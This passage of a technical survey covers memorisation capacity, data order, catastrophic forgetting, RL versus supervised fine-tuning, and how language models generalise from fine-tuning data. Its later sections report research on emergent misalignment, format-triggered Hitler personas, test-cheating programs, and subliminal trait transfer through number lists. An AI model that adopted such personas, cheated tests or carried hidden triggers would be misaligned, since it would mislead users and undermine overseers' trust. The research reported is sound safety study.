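The argument depends on the data having a long tail of rare examples, and it does not cover examples whose labels can be inferred from the rest of the data. Feldman and Zhang tested it in 2020 by training thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of the data. They scored each example by how much more often networks classified it correctly when they had trained on it. Removing the high-scoring examples lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number at random, so memorisation contributed to generalisation.

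### How much can a language model memorise?

A model that produces a sentence hasn't necessarily memorised it. For example, a model that can add may give the right answer to a sum it has never seen. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore count as memorisation only the bits that the trained model saves when compressing a text, compared with a reference model that represents general knowledge of such texts.

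To measure capacity, they used random strings, which have no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They trained small GPT-style transformers on ever larger sets of strings until the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 strings. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

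On real text, test loss was highest when the information in the training set roughly matched the model's capacity, and fell rapidly once the information exceeded that capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model which can't store every example separately has to share information between them.

By this measure, a model with 8 billion weights can hold about 29 billion bits. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, that is 0.002 bits per token, so the model can memorise only a tiny part of the data. Morris and colleagues predict that, for models trained on this much text, one won't be able to tell from the loss whether an average passage was in the training set. The prediction is for average passages in deduplicated text, so it gives little reassurance about a passage that appears hundreds of times.

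The figure of 3.6 does not hold in every setting. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) contrasts it with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight for factual knowledge. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to random labels in another family of transformers and found 0.78 bits per weight. For LoRA fine-tuning, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per trainable weight on one model. Most such measurements are lower bounds, since a model might store more with longer training or a better optimiser.

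### Why the order of examples matters

If the examples are independent given the hypothesis, a Bayesian learner reaches the same posterior whatever order it sees them in, because it only multiplies their probabilities together. Classical theory also treats training data as an unordered set.

SGD breaks this assumption. Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and each step moves it halfway to the latest target. After the targets 0 and then 1 it is at 0.5, but after 1 and then 0 it is at 0.25. If each step instead covers a tenth of the distance, the latest target counts about 38,000 times as much as one from 100 steps earlier. (Steps of 1/t at step t would give the plain average, in which order has no effect.)

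Shuffling the data on every pass spreads this effect evenly but doesn't remove it. In 2020, Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT hundreds of times and found that the order of the data affected the results about as much as the random initial weights of the new output layer. A model's activations can also reveal the order of its training data. In 2025, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on six datasets in turn. A linear classifier using the model's activations then identified whether a name came from an early dataset or a late one with about 90% accuracy.

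### Catastrophic forgetting

The effect is much larger when one task ends before the next begins. McCloskey and Cohen reported in 1989 that a network which had learned to add one to a number lost this ability soon after it began learning to add two. They called this catastrophic interference, but most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

A model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows how forgetting happens. Task A has the input (1, 1) with target 2, and task B has the input (1, 0) with target 0.

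1. From zero, gradient descent on A reaches the weights (1, 1), which fit A exactly.
2. Training on B then changes only w₁, because the second input is zero, and reaches (0, 1).
3. The prediction for A is now 1 instead of 2, although the weights (0, 2) would fit both tasks.

In the opposite order, training ends at (1, 1), which fits A but not B. If the two inputs were perpendicular, training on one task would not change the model's output on the other.

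One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. Alternating between A and B halves the remaining error on each round and converges to (0, 2). Ibrahim and colleagues tested replay on language models in 2024. They raised the learning rate again, lowered it gradually and replayed a small share of the old data. The resulting models matched ones retrained from scratch on all the data. Replaying 5% was enough when both datasets were in English, and they used 25% when the new one was in German.

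Replay requires the old data. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to the old task:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the weight's value after the old task, and Fᵢ estimates how sharply the old task's loss rises as that weight changes. The example also shows a weakness of the penalty, which pulls w₁ and w₂ separately towards 1 even though task A only requires their sum to be 2. It can slow the change in w₁ but can't raise w₂ to compensate. A Bayesian learner would keep the joint constraint and find w₁ = 0, w₂ = 2, but storing the relations between every pair of weights is impractical for a large network.

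### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose its plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Dohare and colleagues showed this in 2024 by training a network on a long series of tasks. In each task, it learned to distinguish two ImageNet classes from 600 training images per class. They gave the network a new output layer for every task and scored it only on the current task, so forgetting earlier tasks could not lower the score. With standard training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network.

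As training went on, many hidden units stopped responding to any input, the weights grew, and the remaining units became more alike. Random initial weights provide varied features, and ordinary training does nothing to restore that variety. Dohare and colleagues addressed this with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a very small share of the least useful units to new random weights. It maintained accuracy over thousands of tasks. Weight decay also helped, and Lyle and colleagues found in 2024 that combining it with layer normalisation was highly effective in their tests.

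These experiments used small networks and abrupt changes of task, so they may exaggerate the problem for a model that trains once on a varied mixture. Something similar may happen in language models, though. In 2025, Springer and colleagues compared two versions of a one-billion-weight model after the same instruction tuning. The version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion.

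### Reinforcement learning forgets less

How much a language model forgets during fine-tuning also depends on where its training answers come from. Supervised fine-tuning uses answers from an outside source, while on-policy reinforcement learning uses answers generated by the current model and makes the rewarded ones more likely.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget when they are fine-tuned with reinforcement learning and with supervised learning. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with each method, then compared the old skills of models that performed equally well on the new task. With reinforcement learning, the language models' scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning produced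 similar gains on the new task only with substantial forgetting, which was worst when the new task was mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that many ways of answering are equally correct, and reinforcement learning leads to one close to what the model already does. For example, suppose a model has to name an even digit and starts out answering 2 50% of the time, 4 30% of the time and 5 20% of the time. Keeping only the correct answers gives 62.5% for 2 and 37.5% for 4, a KL divergence of 0.32 bits from the original model. A model trained with supervision to answer only 4 is also always correct, but its divergence is 1.74 bits. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning converges to the correct policy with the smallest divergence from the starting point.

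They tested whether this divergence predicts forgetting in a small network that had learned digits and clothing and then trained further only on whether digits are odd or even. The divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models the figure was 71%. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence forgot even less than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the choice of answers matters more than the algorithm. (The theorem and the best predictor use the divergence in opposite directions, but in the small network both directions predicted forgetting well.)

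Reinforcement learning also penalises wrong answers, unlike supervised fine-tuning, and Song Lai and colleagues had attributed its reduced forgetting to this penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues used the science questions to separate the effect of the penalty from that of training on the model's own answers. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning, while penalising wrong answers from another model caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning.

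A month later, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached the same conclusion across several tasks, model sizes and model families. It also found that an explicit penalty on divergence was not the main cause. As a remedy that needs less compute, it suggested training on answers the model generates at the start of each pass, which are only approximately on-policy.

Neither work explains why a shift on the new task damages unrelated skills, and Shenfeld and colleagues did not test the largest models. Reinforcement learning is also limited to reinforcing answers that the model sometimes gives. If the correct answer has a probability of one in a million, the model has to generate about a million answers to get its first reward, whereas supervised fine-tuning can teach that answer directly.

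## What language models infer from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from already trained weights, so much of a language model's inductive bias at that stage comes from earlier training data. In Bayesian terms, the posterior after pretraining is the prior for fine-tuning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) shows this directly. When a model was first fine-tuned on one task without a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), what it then learned from a second task under a particular system prompt spread to more contexts, although the second task's training data were the same.

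A few thousand fine-tuning examples don't cover most of the situations in which a model will be used. Models sometimes generalise from them much less than a person would, and sometimes much more.

### Facts that work in only one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". Thirty facts put the name first and another 30 put the description first, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. When the description had come first in training, the largest model could name the person from the description in 96.7% of held-out prompts. When the name had come first, the model never gave the correct name, and assigned it no higher probability than a random one. Including other facts in both orders in the training data did not help.

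The loss explains much of this. Training on the sentence about Barrington adjusts what the model outputs after her name, but does not directly reward it for producing her name after the description. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, got much better results by also training on reversed text, though this may only teach a second fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and found that reversal worked only if the models had been trained to predict the name. The models seemed to store the two directions separately.

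Models reverse the same facts much more easily when the facts are in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the facts about invented celebrities either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. Its accuracy on reversals was near zero after fine-tuning and nearly perfect with the whole dataset in the prompt. The gap was smaller for comparisons between nonsense words. With fine-tuning alone, the model also reversed some facts that belonged to a larger invented taxonomy, perhaps because it could infer the answer from related facts.

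Lampinen and colleagues largely closed the gap by having a model write out rephrasings of the training data and inferences from it, then adding these to the fine-tuning set. The model could evidently draw the inferences, but ordinary fine-tuning did not lead it to do so.

These models are now old, and there seems to be no published test of either result on the frontier models of late 2026. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. A developer can reduce such failures by adding reversed or inferred facts to the training data, so a better score from a newer model wouldn't show that its training generalises differently. In-context learning also doesn't always generalise better than fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages with known grammars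 and found that fine-tuning did better on strings like the training examples, while the two methods did equally well on other strings.

### A fact that no document states

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances between known cities and five places with code names such as "City 50337", which stood for Paris. They used 5,045 examples per place. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away and the distances contained noise, so a single example revealed little about a place's location. After fine-tuning, the model often answered correctly when asked which country City 50337 was in or what people eat there. It scored higher than a baseline in which the same questions used the wrong code names.

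Here GPT-3.5 did worse with examples in its prompt than with fine-tuning, and essentially failed when given up to 200 of the examples without being able to write out its reasoning. The task requires combining many weak clues, which thousands of gradient steps can do, whereas reversing a fact requires using one clear statement in a new way.

The result is consistent with the reversal failure, because the made-up name appears in the question in both training and the test. Plausibly, the model already had a representation of Paris from pretraining, and linking the new name to it fits thousands of distances at once and lets the model use everything else it has learned about Paris. The method was unreliable, though, and in another task the model never learned some simple mathematical functions from examples of their inputs and outputs.

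### Broad misbehaviour from narrow data

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected and 6% on 48 that they had registered in advance.

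In one control experiment, models trained on secure answers to the same requests behaved normally. In another, models were trained on the same insecure code, but the users in the training data asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. These models also behaved normally, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the abnormal behavior.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect after fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, but not after fine-tuning on correct advice. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong ones. Safety training beforehand made little difference.

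Researchers have since reported many related cases:

- Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the same format as the 90, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, according to Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*.
- Training on one narrow political stance can shift a model's answers towards a whole ideology, as *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports.
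- Removing a model's refusals in one subject can reduce them in unrelated subjects (*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*).

The effect varies widely between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the training subject. The average increase in bad behaviour ranged from 57% of the maximum possible increase for Ministral-3-14B to 0.1% for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Matched training on good answers had almost no effect.

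Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture that the fine-tuning method, LoRA, could change only in part. The two newest models had the lowest scores, but eight models trained once on each dataset are too few to show a trend.

### Why the lesson spreads

In one explanation, the training answers serve as evidence about who is writing them. Suppose the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 that the writer means well, and that a well-meaning writer leaves a security flaw unmentioned in 5% of answers while a malicious writer does so in 80%. Each answer with an unmentioned flaw then multiplies the odds of malice by 16, so after three such answers the writer is about four times as likely to be malicious as well-meaning. If the user asked for insecure code, both kinds of writer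 would supply it, so the odds would hardly change. This explanation matches the results of the two controls.

But a writer who means well except when coding would explain the data equally well, so something must make the broad change of character easier to learn than this narrow exception. Soligo and colleagues tested this in 2026. They added a penalty for changing the model's answers to other questions, and the resulting model misbehaved only on the training subject. Without the penalty, training reached a broad solution. This solution fitted the data better than the narrow one for a weight change of the same size, and its fit worsened less when they disturbed the weights. A very small change can be enough to produce the effect. Turner and colleagues did so with a single rank-one LoRA adapter, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

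Pretraining probably makes the broad change easy to learn. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activations before and after fine-tuning and found several directions that had become more active, including one associated with toxic characters. Adding this direction to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from misaligned models' activations suppressed the misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar directions in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these directions and found stories about villains and domination.

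Nadaf looked for such a structure before fine-tuning by giving a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model identical answers after a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recording how its activations differed. Across four unrelated subjects, the differences lay largely along the same few directions. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect.

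This is good evidence that the broad behaviour depends on something already in the model, but removing the directions also prevented the narrow behaviour, so it doesn't show that the two are separable. Nadaf also tested whether the loss is unusually flat along the shared directions, which would let the weights drift that way with little increase in loss. The loss was about seven times more curved along the shared directions than along random ones. In his own runs, the educational version of the insecure code produced at least as many misaligned answers as the original, so the control that best supports the evidence account may not hold for every model.

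Weight size doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, then measured how often they gave it on that subject and on others. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the two rates fell close to one line for most models and training settings. If training favoured broad solutions only because they needed smaller weights, stronger weight decay should have made the line steeper. But the slope hardly changed with weight decay or LoRA rank. Weight decay reduced unsafe advice on other subjects mainly because the model learned the original behaviour less well.

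Changing only the last three layers made a difference. For models trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.37, versus 0.63 when only the first three layers changed. Nobody has explained why. Domingues and colleagues describe the cause of emergent misalignment as contested, because different models and datasets support different accounts.

### Giving the behaviour a reason

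If a stated reason prevents the broad lesson, developers can supply one on purpose. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and left it out at test time. For example, they trained a model on programs that cheat by passing only the visible test, using prompts that asked for such programs. At test time, the model cheated less and wrote more correct programs than a model trained on the same data without the request. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so a difference between training and test prompts alone doesn't explain the result.

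A likely reason is that the instruction leaves less to learn. If it raises the probability of the bad answer from 1% to 90%, the loss on that answer falls from 6.6 bits to 0.15, and the gradient shrinks too. Consistent with this, instructions that produced more of the behaviour before training usually prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four tests. In a fifth test, however, instructions helped even though none had produced any cheating before training.

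Dubiński and colleagues found that the broad behaviour often remains but appears in response to cues from training. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational version of the insecure code were almost never misaligned on the usual questions. When the questions had a similar educational framing, 7.1% of answers were misaligned, although GPT-4o hardly showed the effect. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the Hitler data usually stopped the model from calling itself Hitler. When the test prompt included that instruction, however, the model called itself Hitler nearly every time. Even the opposite instruction in the test prompt often brought the persona back.

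Diluting bad data has the same weakness. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation passed the usual test, but 31.2% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for them as a Python string. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave on prompts that resemble the bad part of its training data. As with the grass detector, the test may not include cases where two rules give different answers.

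### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Emergent misalignment starts from data that a reader could recognise as bad. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect, subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on only the numbers. The student often came to name that animal as its favourite, but only if it shared a base model with the teacher.

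Their theoretical argument concerns a single gradient step. Let teacher and student start from the same weights w₀:

1. The teacher takes a small step εd, where d is the direction that most quickly lowers some loss measuring the trait.
2. On an unrelated input x, its output changes by about ε(g·d), where g = ∇f(x; w₀).
3. The student takes a step to match that output under the squared loss. Its weights move by ηε(g·d)g.
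4. The student's loss on the trait therefore changes by about −ηε(g·d)², which is never positive.

For example, let the model be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the trait be a higher output on (1, 1). Both models start at (0, 0), and the teacher moves to (0.1, 0.1). On the input (2, −1), the teacher outputs 0.1. One training step on this output with η = 0.1 moves the student to (0.02, −0.01), which raises its output on (1, 1) from 0 to 0.01. A student that starts at (0.5, −0.5) also outputs 0 on (1, 1), but the same training lowers that output to −0.14.

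The argument guarantees only that the first step doesn't hurt, and any gain may be tiny. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that this guarantee need not hold once the student has left the shared starting point.

It also fits poorly with experiments on language models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 10,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With LoRA at rank 32, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The effect was weaker at much lower and higher ranks, mostly disappeared when the system prompt at test time differed from the one in training, and disappeared entirely with full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer with full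 fine-tuning in three models, and none with plain SGD even when the training loss was as low as with Adam.

The one-step argument doesn't require low-rank updates or Adam, so it can't explain these differences. Here too, the optimiser and the form of the weight change determine which solution training finds among those that fit equally well. Cloud and colleagues' results on OpenAI's models are harder to interpret this way because the company doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method.

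*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the signal. Filtering for suspicious content would leave the signal intact, because the numbers have no visible connection to wolves.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning preserves old skills better than supervised fine-tuning, and Chu and colleagues argue in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) that it also generalises new ones better. They trained a vision-language model with 11 billion weights on an arithmetic card game and on navigation through real streets, then changed the rules or the appearance of the tasks. Skills learned through reinforcement learning carried over to the new versions, while those learned through supervised fine-tuning mostly didn't. Some supervised training was still useful beforehand because it taught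 the model the required answer format.

Later work attributes much of this gap to the data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that such comparisons often trained the supervised models briefly or without written reasoning. The two methods also usually see different amounts of data, since reinforcement learning generates many attempts at each problem. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave supervised fine-tuning the same total number of attempts as reinforcement learning, and it generalised equally well. It did better than reinforcement learning when the data also came from a suitable mixture of sources. Their experiments used only Qwen models.

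Unwanted generalisation also occurs with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for incorrect answers in a few narrow subjects, and it became broadly misaligned. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number, with no malicious text to imitate, so the persona must have come largely from what the model had already learned.
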